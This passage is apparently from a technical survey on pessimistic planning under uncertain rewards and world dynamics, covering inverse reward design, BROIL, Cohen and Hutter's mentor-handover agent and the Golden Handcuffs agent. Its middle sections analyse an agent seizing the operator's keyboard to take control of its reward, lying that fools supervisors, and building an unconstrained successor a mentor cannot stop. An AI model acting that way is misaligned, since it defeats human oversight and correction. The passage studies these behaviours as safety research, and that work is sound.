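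The results support the method, but the setting is favourable to it. Lava covers a twentieth of the map, so a safe detour usually exists and the robot loses little by being cautious. The cautious robot both infers a posterior over reward functions and plans for the worst case under it, so the comparison does not separate the effects of these two changes.

### Doubt does nothing until the planner uses it

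Inference alone would not have kept the robot out of the lava. Suppose its prior for lava's weight is uniform from −1 to +1. Training does not change that distribution, so the mean stays at 0, and a robot that maximises the average return will walk over lava as if the designer had declared it harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this by sampling reward functions from the posterior and choosing the trajectory that does best under the worst of them.

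Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, use the same kind of likelihood but do not plan cautiously. Their designer writes a separate proxy reward for each training environment, and the robot multiplies the likelihoods together. In studies with a grid world and a robot arm, this took people 51.4% less time on average than writing one reward function for all the environments, and the resulting plans had 69.8% less regret (shortfall from the best possible return) in new environments. These gains come from better human evidence about the reward. The robot plans with the posterior mean, which ignores its uncertainty about the reward, as Ratner and colleagues acknowledge. On terrain absent from all the training environments, it would still act on the mean of its prior.

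Javed and colleagues come closer to isolating the planning step, because they use the same technique to infer the posterior for both methods they compare, one that plans on the mean and one that gives extra weight to bad cases. In one test, a simulated arm has to reach a target on a table with a region that might be good or bad to enter. The arm learns that the target is good from five comparisons between pairs of demonstrations, but no demonstration enters the region. The posterior weight on the region ranges from −1 to +1, with a slightly positive mean. In episodes of 200 steps, the arm that planned on the mean spent an average of 13.5 steps in the region, and the cautious arm spent 1.7. The cautious arm also spent more time on target, 102.0 steps compared with 94.5. The results varied a lot between episodes and come from only three training runs, so the difference in time on target may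 be noise.

Their experiment with a rubbish-collecting robot is clearer evidence that caution can improve ordinary performance. The robot learns from three comparisons meant to teach it to pick up rubbish and stay out of a grey border area. In all the preferred demonstrations it also spends time on white floor, so the posterior mean reward is about as high for white floor as for rubbish. The robot that planned with this mean collected 1.6 pieces of rubbish per episode. Many other plausible reward functions give white floor zero or negative reward, so a cautious robot can't do well under them by staying there. The cautious robot collected 8.4 pieces and spent 0.1 steps in the grey area, compared with 1.2 steps for the robot that used the mean. Javed and colleagues report the best of several settings for the degree of caution, which somewhat overstates the benefit, but the gap is large.

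This resembles conservative Q-learning, where pessimism raised returns because maximising over estimated action values favoured overestimates. An agent that optimises the mean reward can similarly exploit an accidental feature of it, and planning against several reward functions that could explain the evidence removes much of the incentive to do so.

A small example from Bajgar and colleagues isolates the planning step by keeping the posterior fixed and changing only how many standard deviations the agent subtracts from each uncertain reward. The agent knows the reward of every square in a grid except one, for which its prior has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. Its one demonstration does not pass through that square and is consistent with either crossing it or going round it. If the agent plans with the posterior mean, crossing has a value of 8.0 and going round has a value of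 5.2, so it crosses. If it subtracts two standard deviations, the value of crossing falls to 2.7 and it goes round. Each standard deviation lowers the value of crossing by about 2.65, so subtracting only one would leave the two routes almost level.

### One worst case or many

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give two ways to take a worst case over a sample of reward functions w₁, w₂, and so on. The first fixes one reward function for the whole trip:

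choose the trip ξ that maximises min over i of wᵢ · φ(ξ).

The second takes the minimum afresh at every step:

choose the trip ξ that maximises Σ over t of [ min over i of wᵢ · φ(sₜ) ],

where sₜ is the state at step t.

The per-step rule is more pessimistic. Suppose a short cut crosses a clover patch and a moss patch, and the designers are known to care about exactly one of them, which they would score at −15. The rest of the trip returns 9. Under the first rule, the worst case is 9 − 15 = −6, whichever patch it is. The per-step rule subtracts 15 for each patch and gives 9 − 30 = −21, although no reward function under consideration penalizes both. If the only other route returned −10, the robot would take the short cut under the first rule but not under the per-step rule. Rectangular sets produced the same excess caution with wet clay and dry sand.

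Hadfield-Menell and colleagues nevertheless found the per-step rule substantially more robust in preliminary tests. They suspect this is because the sample is limited. The per-step rule needs only one sampled reward function that penalises clover and another that penalises moss. A whole-trip rule needs a single sampled function that is the worst case for every kind of square at once, and a small sample may not contain one. The extra pessimism therefore compensates for an approximate posterior. Huang and colleagues, who apply one reward function to the whole problem, suggest that the sampled approach may be too pessimistic.

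### Worse than what?

Both rules face the problem of where to set the zero point for reward. Suppose the robot can take a gravel drive or a meadow path, and two reward functions fit its evidence equally well.

| | Drive | Meadow | Meadow minus drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reward function | 0 | 5 | +5 |
| Second reward function | 10 | 4 | −6 |
| Worst case | 0 | 4 | −6 |

Judged by total return, the meadow is the cautious choice, since its worst case is 4 and the drive's is 0. If we subtract the drive's features from those of both routes, the drive scores 0 under either reward function, while the meadow scores +5 under the first and −6 under the second, so the drive becomes the cautious choice. The designers' preferences haven't changed, because the subtraction leaves the difference between the two routes' returns the same under each reward function.

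An averaging robot avoids this problem. With equal weights, the drive averages 5 and the meadow 4.5, and the drive stays ahead by 0.5 after any shift. A worst-case robot compares scores across reward functions, even though only the differences within each function are meaningful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the designer shifts the features so that one action always scores zero, a worst-case robot will choose that action unless the alternative is better under every sampled reward function. The zero point of the features is usually arbitrary, so someone has to choose a reference point deliberately.

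They tried three. The first sets the starting state to zero under every reward function, which encourages the robot to stay where it is when it is very unsure. The second subtracts the score of the average behaviour in training, so that an unsure robot tries to match what it would have done there. The third subtracts

cᵢ = log ∫ exp( wᵢ · φ(ξ) ) dξ,

a measure of how much reward the environment offers under wᵢ. The robot then looks for a trip that compares well with the alternatives under every reward function.

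Using training behaviour as the reference point worked best in Lavaland. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the training and test maps, which meant the robot could usually find a route much like one it could have taken in training. They expect the best reference point to vary with the situation. Staying put, for example, is a sensible default for a robot in a garden but a bad one for a car on a motorway. Choosing a reference point is in effect a judgement about what is safe when in doubt.

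*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) shows how an agent's behavior can depend on whether it judges a plan by total return or by return relative to the demonstrator's. The agent sees one demonstration, which shows some preference for white squares over red ones but leaves uncertain whether a short cut through red is worth taking. It then has to find its way out from a corner that the demonstration never visited. Both versions of the agent are as averse to risk as the method allows, and plan for the worst 5% of the posterior over reward functions. The version that uses total return takes a short cut through a red square, because some plausible reward functions penalize white squares too, and the penalties add up over a long walk. The version that subtracts what the demonstrator would have earned under the same reward function avoids red completely.

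A designer who has a trusted demonstration therefore has good reason to use it as the reference point. Caution then means doing no worse than the demonstrator, a standard that is easier to defend than a zero point set by how the features are defined.

### How much weight the worst case deserves

Huang and colleagues do without probabilities. They watch an expert and keep every reward function under which the expert's policy comes within ε of the best possible return. If μ stands for a policy's expected discounted feature counts and μ_E for the expert's, the set contains every w such that

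w · μ_E ≥ w · μ − ε for every achievable μ.

The agent then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case return over the set of possible reward functions. Experts in different environments add more conditions that these functions must satisfy, which is how the second expert on the cart track narrowed the set.

The result can differ from imitation. Suppose an expert takes the top of two routes, which earns 100 under one reward function and 70 under another, while the bottom route earns 90 under both. With ε = 25, both reward functions are consistent with the expert's choice. An agent that must match the expert under each of them takes the top route. An agent that plans for the worst case takes the bottom route, which guarantees 90 instead of 70.

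Huang and colleagues prove that an algorithm can find this policy in polynomial time if it has an exact method for solving ordinary decision processes. They also give a more practical version framed as a repeated game. In each round, the agent finds a good policy for the reward functions chosen so far, with random noise added, and an adversary finds a bad reward function for the policies chosen so far. After T rounds, the average of the agent's policies falls short of the best worst-case return by an amount that shrinks like 1/√T.

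In Huang and colleagues' gridworld test, the expert acted on a 10 × 10 map with four kinds of terrain, and the agent acted on a 50 × 50 map with five. The agent avoided the fifth kind completely and otherwise favoured the same terrains as the expert. When movement was partly random, the agent kept further away from unknown terrain, because it could slip into a place whose reward was uncertain.

They argue that their method is more robust than inverse reward design because it assumes no distribution over rewards. That is true for terrain where the expert provides evidence. The expert provides none for the fifth terrain, so the method allows it any weight between −1 and 1. The worst case is −1 because the designer chose that limit. With a limit of −0.1, the agent might have walked across. The bound therefore influences the agent's behavior as a prior does in other methods, and it deserves as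 much scrutiny.

Brown and colleagues object to pure worst-case planning on practical grounds. A car that meets an unknown object on the road should treat it as a hazard, but a vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern has much less to fear. Ignoring expected return can produce absurd behaviour even where the stakes are high, such as a car that never joins a busy motorway. Their method, BROIL, lets the designer set the balance. It chooses the policy that maximises

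λ × average return + (1 − λ) × CVaR of the return,

where the average and the CVaR both range over the reward posterior. At λ = 1 the agent plans on the mean reward, and at λ = 0 it considers only the worst fraction of cases. For the robot at the sown bed, the short cut averages 7.5 and has a CVaR of 1.5 over the worst fifth, while the road returns 6 for certain. The short cut wins when 7.5λ + 1.5(1 − λ) exceeds 6, which means when λ is above 0.75.

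BROIL solves this as a linear programme, a standard kind of problem in which both the objective and the constraints are linear. Instead of choosing actions directly, the programme chooses u(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. The return under a reward function rᵢ is then the sum rᵢ · u. With N reward functions sampled from the posterior, each with probability pᵢ, and α as the worst fraction, the programme maximises

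λ Σ pᵢ (rᵢ · u) + (1 − λ) [ z − (1/α) Σ pᵢ max( z − rᵢ · u, 0 ) ]

over u and the extra number z. The part in square brackets is the same formula for CVaR as before, which R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev proposed in 2000. The constraints require visits to each state to balance the agent's starts and arrivals there, with discounting. To recover the policy, the agent divides u(s, a) by the total for all actions in s. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop, without the rectangularity assumption that robust planners often need.

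Brown and colleagues tested their method on a factory machine that ages through four states. In each state the agent can replace parts or do nothing, and it knows the dynamics but not the costs. Replacing parts has a normally distributed cost. Doing nothing has a low average cost but a small chance of a very high one, and that chance grows as the machine ages. They drew 2,000 sets of costs and defined the tail as the worst 1%. At λ = 1, the agent never replaced parts, because doing nothing cost less on average. At λ = 0, it always replaced parts in the fourth state and randomized between the two actions in the second and third, to hedge between the two kinds of cost. Intermediate settings gave up a little average return for much better results in the tail.

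The method that Javed and colleagues tested on the arm and the rubbish robot extends this objective to continuous movements and unknown dynamics. The parameter λ controls how strongly each update concentrates on the reward functions under which the current policy does badly. The researchers found that training can become unstable when λ is close to 0, where the agent learns mostly from its worst cases, a small and shifting part of its evidence. On a navigation task, the fully cautious setting (λ = 0) had worse average and tail performance than λ = 0.2.

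Approximation errors in the posterior are another limit on what caution can achieve. Most earlier ways of computing a full reward posterior from demonstrations work only in small problems, because they have to solve a planning problem again for each candidate reward. Bajgar and colleagues work backwards. They fit a neural network that gives a probability distribution over Q*, the Q-function of the best policy, and derive the rewards from

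R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ × expected value of [ max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ].

This needs only one step per reward, and the method can learn from the raw pixels of Atari games. On 100 random 8 × 8 grids, its 90% intervals contained the true reward of a square 90.1% of the time. The intervals from AVRIL, an earlier fast method, did so only 52.1% of the time, so an agent using AVRIL would often have placed high confidence in wrong reward estimates.

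But cautious planning brought little benefit on those grids. Bajgar and colleagues scaled returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the optimal one scores 100 under the true reward. With their method, optimising for the worst tenth of the posterior raised the return in that tenth from 49.0 to 49.7, well within the margin of error, and reduced the average return over the posterior from 106.4 to 89.6. With a slower method that samples the posterior accurately, the same optimisation raised the return in the worst tenth from 59.9 to 62.1 and reduced the average from 112.1 to 107.7. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that their approximation represents the tail of the posterior less faithfully than its mean, and a worst-case planner depends on the tail.

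These grids have random rewards in every square and no rare disaster like lava, so there is less for caution to prevent. They do show that caution can rule out the policy the designers would have wanted. The truly optimal policy scored −4.1 in the worst tenth of the posterior because it crossed squares about which the demonstrations gave little information, so a cautious agent would reject it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot that avoids lava out of this kind of caution will also avoid a giant pot of gold, and they expect that it will need to ask its designer follow-up questions.

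## Guarding against both at once: the worst case over whole models of the world

Inverse reward design treats the value of lava as uncertain, and robust planning treats the robot's map as uncertain. Each assumes the other part is correct, so the designers must decide in advance which part of the robot's knowledge might be wrong. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) avoids that decision. Its agent plans for the worst case over whole models of the world, each of which predicts both what the agent will observe and what reward it will receive. The same uncertainty set can therefore include mistakes about the ground and mistakes about what the designers want.

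### One list of models

A world-model takes the whole history of actions, observations and rewards, and the next action, and gives probabilities for the next observation and reward. World-models need not be Markov, so an action's consequences may depend on something the agent did long ago. The agent starts with a countable list of world-models, gives each a prior weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule after every step. The agent observes its rewards, so a model that predicts them badly loses weight.

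At each step the agent ranks the models by weight and keeps them from the top down until their combined weight exceeds a number β, which the designers set between 0 and 1. It then chooses

the policy π that maximises min over kept models ν of V(π, ν),

where V is the expected discounted return, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Cohen and Hutter call this minimum the policy's pessimistic value.

Suppose the robot at the edge of the strange ground has three models.

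| World-model | Weight | Road | Short cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ground is firm and carries no penalty | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| The ground is a little slippery | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| The designers punish any crossing | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

With β = 0.8, the robot keeps the first two models, whose weights add up to 0.9. The short cut's worst case is 0.7, so the robot crosses. With β = 0.95, it needs all three models, the worst case falls to 0.1, and it takes the road. The designers only made the robot consider less probable models, but one of these happened to concern the objective, so the robot doubted its objective without being told to.

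This minimum evaluates the whole plan under each kept model separately, so it cannot combine wet clay with dry sand, as a minimum over a rectangular set can. The approximate algorithm in Cohen and Hutter's appendix loses this advantage because it takes a new minimum at every step.

### When the agent hands over

A pessimistic agent has little reason to explore, so it could miss good strategies for ever. Cohen and Hutter therefore give it a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe, that can choose actions for it. The agent keeps a second list, of policies the mentor might be following, and updates it whenever the mentor acts.

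To decide whether to hand over, the agent draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random from its posteriors. It calculates X, the return that this mentor would earn in this world, and compares it with Y, the highest pessimistic value the agent can secure by itself. The mentor takes over if

X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0,

where Z is positive random noise, for example a number drawn evenly from between 0 and 2.

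Suppose the robot is certain that its mentor would take the short cut. With β = 0.95, Y is 0.6. The robot draws the first model with probability 0.6, which makes X = 0.9 and gives a 15% chance that the noise is below the gap of 0.3 between X and Y. It draws the second with probability 0.3, and the chance is then 5%. The third never leads to a handover. The robot therefore hands over 10.5% of the time. With β = 0.8, Y rises to 0.7 and the robot hands over only 6% of the time. More pessimism means more handovers because the agent's value, Y, comes from its worst model, while the mentor's value, X, comes from a sampled one.

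Cohen and Hutter call Y = 0 the zero condition. It arises when, for every policy, at least one kept model predicts zero reward. The agent then always hands over control.

### Respecting precedent

The theorems assume that the true environment is on the agent's list of world-models and that the mentor's policy is on its list of mentor-models. They also assume that the agent's actual rewards never fall below some small positive number, which ensures that the zero condition occurs only finitely often.

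Under these assumptions, with probability 1, any shortfall in the agent's expected return relative to the mentor's shrinks to zero. The probability of a handover also tends to zero. Neither result bounds how long this takes. Cohen and Hutter note that the usual bounds on lost return are impossible in environments this general, because an agent may fall into a trap it cannot escape.

The agent can end up doing better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action that gives a reward of 1 and another that gives a reward of 1/2. The agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

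The main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before, such as the robot's first drive over a flower bed. For any such event E, one can define a twin of the true environment that behaves identically until E happens and then gives zero reward for ever. The agent's observations before E can't distinguish the two, so the ratio of their weights stays fixed until then. As long as the twin is among the kept models, any plan that immediately causes E has a pessimistic value of 0. The agent itself therefore does not cause E, because it chooses a plan with a positive value or, if it has none, hands over to the mentor.

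The twin could still drop out of the kept set if misleading evidence lowered the weight of the true environment, and the twin's weight with it. Cohen and Hutter bound the probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time by

(1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the prior weight of the true environment and c is the twin's weight divided by w. If w is 1/2 and c is one in a million, a failure probability of 1% requires β = 0.999999995. A long period under the mentor's control can raise w before the agent starts to act, but it leaves c unchanged.

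The designers do not have to define E. They only need a list of models that contains its twin, and Cohen and Hutter guarantee this by including every model that a computer can run within certain limits of time and memory. The theorem then covers every event that a program can recognise within slightly tighter limits. In an informal forum post with the same title as the paper, Cohen gives the example "Everyone is probably about to be dead" (michaelcohen, 2020). He adds that the theorem covers actions that cause an event immediately. Taking an action that will probably cause the event later also counts as an event, but recognising it may take more computation than the limits allow.

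Robust planning has no counterpart to this theorem. Cohen and Hutter object that the methods of Iyengar and of Nilim and El Ghaoui need approximate transition probabilities for every state, which an agent could learn only by visiting the failure states it is supposed to avoid.

### Satisfaction or keystrokes

The same calculation can also account for doubt about the objective, as an informal example from Cohen and Hutter shows. An operator watches an advanced agent and types in its rewards. Two world-models fit everything the agent has seen. In one, the reward depends on how satisfied the operator is, and in the other, it depends on which keys someone presses on the keyboard. Both models predict the same rewards for ordinary work, because a satisfied operator presses the right keys, but they predict different rewards if the agent seizes the keyboard.

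Suppose ordinary work returns 0.8 under both models, and seizing the keyboard returns 1 under the keystroke model and 0.05 under the satisfaction model. If the keystroke model has a weight of 0.9, seizing the keyboard returns 0.905 on average, so an agent that maximizes the average return will seize it. An agent with β = 0.95 keeps both models, so its worst case for seizing the keyboard is 0.05 and it continues ordinary work. With β = 0.85, it would keep only the keystroke model and seize the keyboard.

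Both models contain the same room, operators and keyboard. In Markov decision process notation, they share the transition dynamics P but differ in the reward function r. The agent treats the rule that produces its reward as another unknown part of its environment, so its posterior over world-models includes a posterior over reward functions.

Pessimism also changes which experiments the agent has reason to run. An agent that averages over models might gain by seizing the keyboard once, since the result would show which model is right. The pessimistic agent assigns that experiment no more value than it has under the satisfaction model, which is very little.

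Cohen and Hutter do not claim to have settled the matter. They are more confident in the worrying half of the argument, that a capable agent would think of the keystroke model, than in the reassuring half.

### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, produce similar behaviour without taking a minimum over models. They start from AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which averages over every computable environment and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. They widen the range of rewards the agent believes possible to between −L and 1, where L is a large number, while the real rewards stay between 0 and 1. An agent used to rewards near the top of this range could therefore lose far more from a new scheme than it could gain.

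If the agent gives probability p to a future in which every reward is −L, its expected return is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. A mentor takes over whenever the best available expected return is −1 or lower, which must happen once p reaches 2/(L + 1). A 2% probability of disaster is therefore enough when L = 99, and 0.2% is enough when L = 999. In Cohen and Hutter's agent, by contrast, an improbable model counts as much as any other if it is in the kept set, and otherwise has no effect.

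The suspicion comes from AIXI's prior, which includes environments that behave normally until some condition holds and pay −L from then on. If a short program can pick out the present moment as the first time that something has happened, then the environment in which disaster starts now also has a short description and a substantial weight. Ebtekar and Cohen use the length of the shortest such program as a measure of how novel a moment is. They prove that the optimising part of the agent never causes an event E before a mentor does if

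L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

where K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E, and C is a constant. This guarantee is certain, where Cohen and Hutter's is only probable, but each extra bit needed to describe E doubles the required L. A larger L also protects against repetition. If L is 1,000 times the minimum, the optimiser will not cause any of the first 36 occurrences.

The agent also hands control to a mentor at random, to learn from its mentors. It does so at step t with probability t^(−1/3), which falls to 1 in 100 by the millionth step, when each handover lasts about 23 steps for γ = 0.9. Over the first T steps, the number of steps at which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows at most slightly faster than T^(2/3), so their share of all steps tends to zero. This improves on Cohen and Hutter's result, which covers only one mentor and gives no rate.

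The bounds still allow for a very long apprenticeship. The expected number of safety handovers is at most

L / (1 − γ) × ln(1/w),

where w is again the prior weight of the true environment. Take an event with a 20-bit description, ignore the constant C, and suppose that γ = 0.9 and the true environment needs 100 bits. The bound is then about 730 million steps. The real number could be far smaller, but the theorem does not promise that.

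### What the merged doubt leaves out

Ebtekar and Cohen argue that doubts about rewards and dynamics should be treated together because novelty is a warning sign for both. An agent that avoids unfamiliar situations does not have to work out whether its predictions or its reward is wrong. This helps because designers often cannot tell in advance which error they will face.

The precedent theorems do not require a model with the intended objective. They protect the flower bed if driving over it would be new and the mentor would never do it, whatever the agent believes about what the designers want. The satisfaction argument does require such a model, and that model must keep enough weight to stay in the set.

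That condition is hard to meet when the operators make mistakes. Suppose the mentor regularly drives the robot over a sown bed without knowing it, the damage stays hidden until spring, and the operators type in high rewards. In one model, the reward depends on what the operators really want, which includes an undamaged bed, and each high reward has a probability of 0.1. In a second model, the reward depends on what the operators can see, and each high reward has a probability of 0.9. After five crossings, the evidence favours the second model by 59,049 to 1. The first model, which has the intended objective, drops out of the kept set because it predicts the typed rewards badly. Relying on precedent doesn't help for long either, because the mentor regularly crosses the bed.

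Cohen and Hutter's own proof leads to the same conclusion. They show that the predictions of all the kept models eventually merge with the true probabilities of what the agent will observe, including rewards, under its own policy. The true rewards here are the recorded ones, so a model of the designers' wishes can remain among the kept models only while those wishes match the recorded reward for what the agent ordinarily does.

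A later post, *Safety cases for Pessimism*, relies on this agreement. It describes a version that developers could train, in which an adversary looks for a world-model that predicts low rewards but fits the data almost as well as the best model. The agent then trains inside that world-model. If every lie in the data was punished, the adversary can choose a model in which all lies are punished, even if only detected lies are punished in the most likely model, and the agent learns not to lie. But if the data include many lies that fooled the supervisors and earned high rewards, a model in which all lies are punished no longer fits them.

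The true environment may also be missing from the list. This is unlikely if the list contains all computable models, but any list a real machine can search will be much shorter. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) warns that Bayesian agents can then become confident in wrong conclusions. Its agent uses hypotheses that leave some facts open and chooses the action with the best worst case. In a test environment, it had lower worst-case regret than classical agents. This approach relaxes the assumption that one hypothesis must be exactly right, but the agent would still not consider an objective that none of its hypotheses allows for.

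### The cost of enough pessimism

Cohen and Hutter concede that their agent is practical only with very simple model classes. Their approximate algorithm examines every possible sequence of actions, observations and rewards up to a planning horizon. With two possible actions, two observations, two rewards and γ = 0.9, an accuracy of 0.01 requires a horizon of 44 steps, or about 5 × 10³⁹ sequences. The Golden Handcuffs agent is not computable.

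Even with unlimited computing power, a safe value of β might leave the agent with little to do. michaelcohen says it is unclear how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that people could trust. In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah infers that the agent may end up always deferring. The theorems rule this out in the limit, since the probability of a handover tends to zero, but that may take a very long time. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that under a prior like AIXI's, confidence that no future reward will ever be negative can grow more slowly than any computable function. Their proof avoids this by relying on confidence about the near future, which grows faster.

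Approximation could bring the problem back. In *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, Suwandi (2026) considers replacing the ideal predictor in the Golden Handcuffs agent with a learned one. If the probabilities the two predictors assign to any outcome differ by at most b, their estimates of the best return can differ by up to (L + 1)b. A cautious designer would raise the handover threshold by that amount to ensure that the agent hands over whenever the ideal agent would. With L = 999 and b = 0.002, the threshold rises from −1 to 1. No return can exceed 1, so the agent always hands over.

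An error of 0.002 is already a strict requirement, and it is hardest to meet after rare histories, where it matters most. Suwandi shows that after a history that occurs once in 10,000 training runs, the predictor's error, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, may be 10,000 times its overall training budget. He also constructs a case in which the approximate agent hands over exactly when the ideal one would and still fails to avoid the event.

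The Golden Handcuffs agent refuses good novelties as well as bad ones. If a cure for a disease would be a simple unprecedented event that no mentor could bring about, the agent will not bring it about either. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, if someone can establish their safety. They also warn that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and that a mentor may then be unable to stop that successor.

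*Safety cases for Pessimism* describes excessive caution as a graceful failure, which is fair when a safe default exists and someone is there to take over. It also proposes being pessimistic only about selected questions, such as whether the agent is lying, and neutral about the rest. This would let the agent do more, but the designers would again have to decide in advance which questions warrant pessimism.

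## Whether the two kinds of doubt are different problems

Uncertainty about rewards and uncertainty about dynamics pose different problems because the return depends on the reward function in a much simpler way than it depends on the dynamics. This affects what an agent should calculate and how hard the calculation is. The two can still be handled together, as in Cohen and Hutter's agent, which keeps both kinds of uncertainty in one list of hypotheses and applies one formula to them.

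### How the return depends on each

A policy's occupancy measure d(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. (BROIL's variable u is the same quantity.) If r(s, a) is the expected reward for that step, the return is

return = Σ r(s, a) d(s, a),

where the sum runs over all states and actions. With the dynamics and the policy fixed, d is a fixed list of numbers, so the return is linear in the reward. If the robot visits the flower bed twice, lowering the bed's reward by 5 always lowers the return by 10.

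The dynamics affect the return through d. Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, write the occupancy of the states as

d = μ (I − γP)⁻¹,

where μ gives the probabilities of the starting states, I is the identity matrix and P gives the probabilities of moving between states under the policy. The inverse stands for the endless sum I + γP + γ²P² + …, with one term for each number of steps. Transition probabilities therefore multiply one another, and the return isn't linear in them.

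Suppose a robot's path crosses the same tile twice, and the tile is either always safe or always fatal, with equal odds. The robot survives both crossings if the tile is safe, so its chance of survival is 0.5. A planner that averages the two possibilities into one model gives each crossing a survival chance of 0.5 and calculates 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If completing the path is worth 10, dying is worth 0 and staying at home is worth 4, setting out is the better choice because its expected value is 5, but the planner calculates 2.5 and keeps the robot at home.

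The merged model treats the second crossing as a separate risk, although a robot that survives the first crossing is certain to survive the second. Merging can also make a plan look safer than it is. If the path crosses two tiles once each and exactly one of them is fatal, the robot never gets through, but the merged model again gives it a 0.25 chance of survival.

Now let the tile be safe, with an unknown cost of either 0 or 10 per crossing. Averaging over the two reward functions gives an expected cost of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 20 = 10 for two crossings. Merging them gives a cost of 5 per crossing, and again 10 in total. With two tiles of which exactly one costs 10, both calculations still give 10. The general rule is

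Σ pᵢ (rᵢ · d) = (Σ pᵢ rᵢ) · d,

where pᵢ is the probability of reward function rᵢ. It holds for every policy whose occupancy measure does not depend on which reward function is true. This is why an agent that maximises the average behaves as if it were certain of the mean reward, provided that it cannot learn more.

The case is different when the agent can learn more about the reward as it acts. Suppose the robot can avoid the tile by taking a detour that costs 4. If it plans with the mean reward, it takes the detour both times, for a total cost of 8. But if someone will tell it the tile's true cost after one crossing, it should cross once to find out. Its total cost is then 0 if the tile is free and 10 + 4 = 14 if it isn't, an average of 7. The number of crossings now depends on the reward function, so the robot no longer has the same occupancy measure in both cases.

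The difference between rewards and dynamics also disappears when the agent meets each uncertain thing only once and the uncertain things are independent. The two tiles were not independent, because exactly one of them was fatal. In the original short-cut example, the two slip chances average 0.048, and a single crossing at that chance returns 7.61, which is also the average return over the two models. *Robust, Risk-Sensitive, and Data-driven Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Le Tallec, 2007) gives a more general result. If the uncertainty is separate for each state and the process never revisits a state it has left, a modified Bellman equation gives the best average performance.

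### What a computer can solve

When only the rewards are uncertain, the occupancy measures that the agent can achieve all satisfy one set of linear equations, the balance constraints in BROIL. A worst case over a list of reward functions is then a linear programme:

choose d and z to maximise z, subject to z ≤ rᵢ · d for every i.

BROIL's CVaR objective also works this way. It needs no rectangularity assumption because the programme evaluates the whole occupancy measure under each reward function instead of solving for nature's choice state by state.

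Uncertain dynamics break this method. Each model has its own balance equations and gives the same policy a different occupancy measure. The planner has to ensure that all these measures come from one policy, which means that the fraction d(s, a) / d(s) must be the same under every model. This condition multiplies unknowns by unknowns, so the problem is no longer linear or even convex. (In a convex problem, a solver that keeps improving its answer can't get stuck at a false best.)

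Le Tallec shows that, without rectangularity, finding the best worst-case policy is NP-hard even when the uncertain parameters have only two possible values. No known method for NP-hard problems stays fast as the problem grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models* (Steimle et al., 2021) describes finding one policy with the highest weighted average value across several models as NP-hard too, and reports that exact methods had handled only small problems. If only the reward function differs between the models, the task is an ordinary decision process with the mean reward.

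These results concern policies that don't remember the past. If the parameters are unknown but constant, an agent could do better by learning them as it goes, but Le Tallec reports that the problem then becomes PSPACE-hard, which is generally believed to be harder still.

Uncertainty about rewards and uncertainty about dynamics can differ in computational difficulty when the uncertainty set links different states. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) assumes that only a limited number of states will depart from their expected parameters at once, so an agent need not prepare for the worst in every state. This problem can be intractable in general. The paper proves that it is solvable in polynomial time if only the rewards are uncertain, each state's set of possible rewards is simple enough to optimise over, and the agent may randomise. Finding the best deterministic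 policy under such a limit is NP-hard, even with two time periods and a single final reward that may change.

### Percentiles

It would be tempting to conclude that reward uncertainty is easy and dynamics uncertainty is hard. Percentile criteria show that this is too simple. They ask for the highest return that a policy will reach with a stated probability:

choose the policy and y to maximise y, subject to P(return ≥ y) ≥ 1 − ε.

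At ε = 0.2, the short cut over the sown bed has a percentile value of 9, so a robot using the percentile crosses the bed. A robot using CVaR over the worst fifth of cases stays on the road, because CVaR, unlike the percentile, accounts for how bad the cases beyond the cut-off are.

Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, studied these criteria for uncertain rewards and for uncertain transitions. They found some forms efficiently solvable and others "highly intractable". The solvable case for rewards is the Gaussian one, which Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023) restate in *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity*. If the rewards have a known joint normal distribution, the return is also normal, because it is a weighted sum of rewards. Its percentile is

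y = mean return − z × √(dᵀ Σ d),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the rewards and z is about 1.64 for ε = 5%. Maximising this is a second-order cone programme, a convex problem that standard software solves efficiently.

The formula also implies that such an agent prefers to spread its risk over different tiles. Suppose each tile has a mean reward of −5 and a standard deviation of 5. Crossing one tile twice has a mean of −10 and a standard deviation of 10, so its percentile is −26.4. Crossing two independent tiles once each has the same mean but a standard deviation of only 7.1, which gives a higher percentile of −21.6.

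Ruan and colleagues point out that this reformulation fails for general distributions. Three equally likely reward functions are enough for a counterexample. If ε is one third, a plan may fail under one of them.

| | First | Second | Third | Percentile | CVaR, worst third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Plan B | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Even mixture | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

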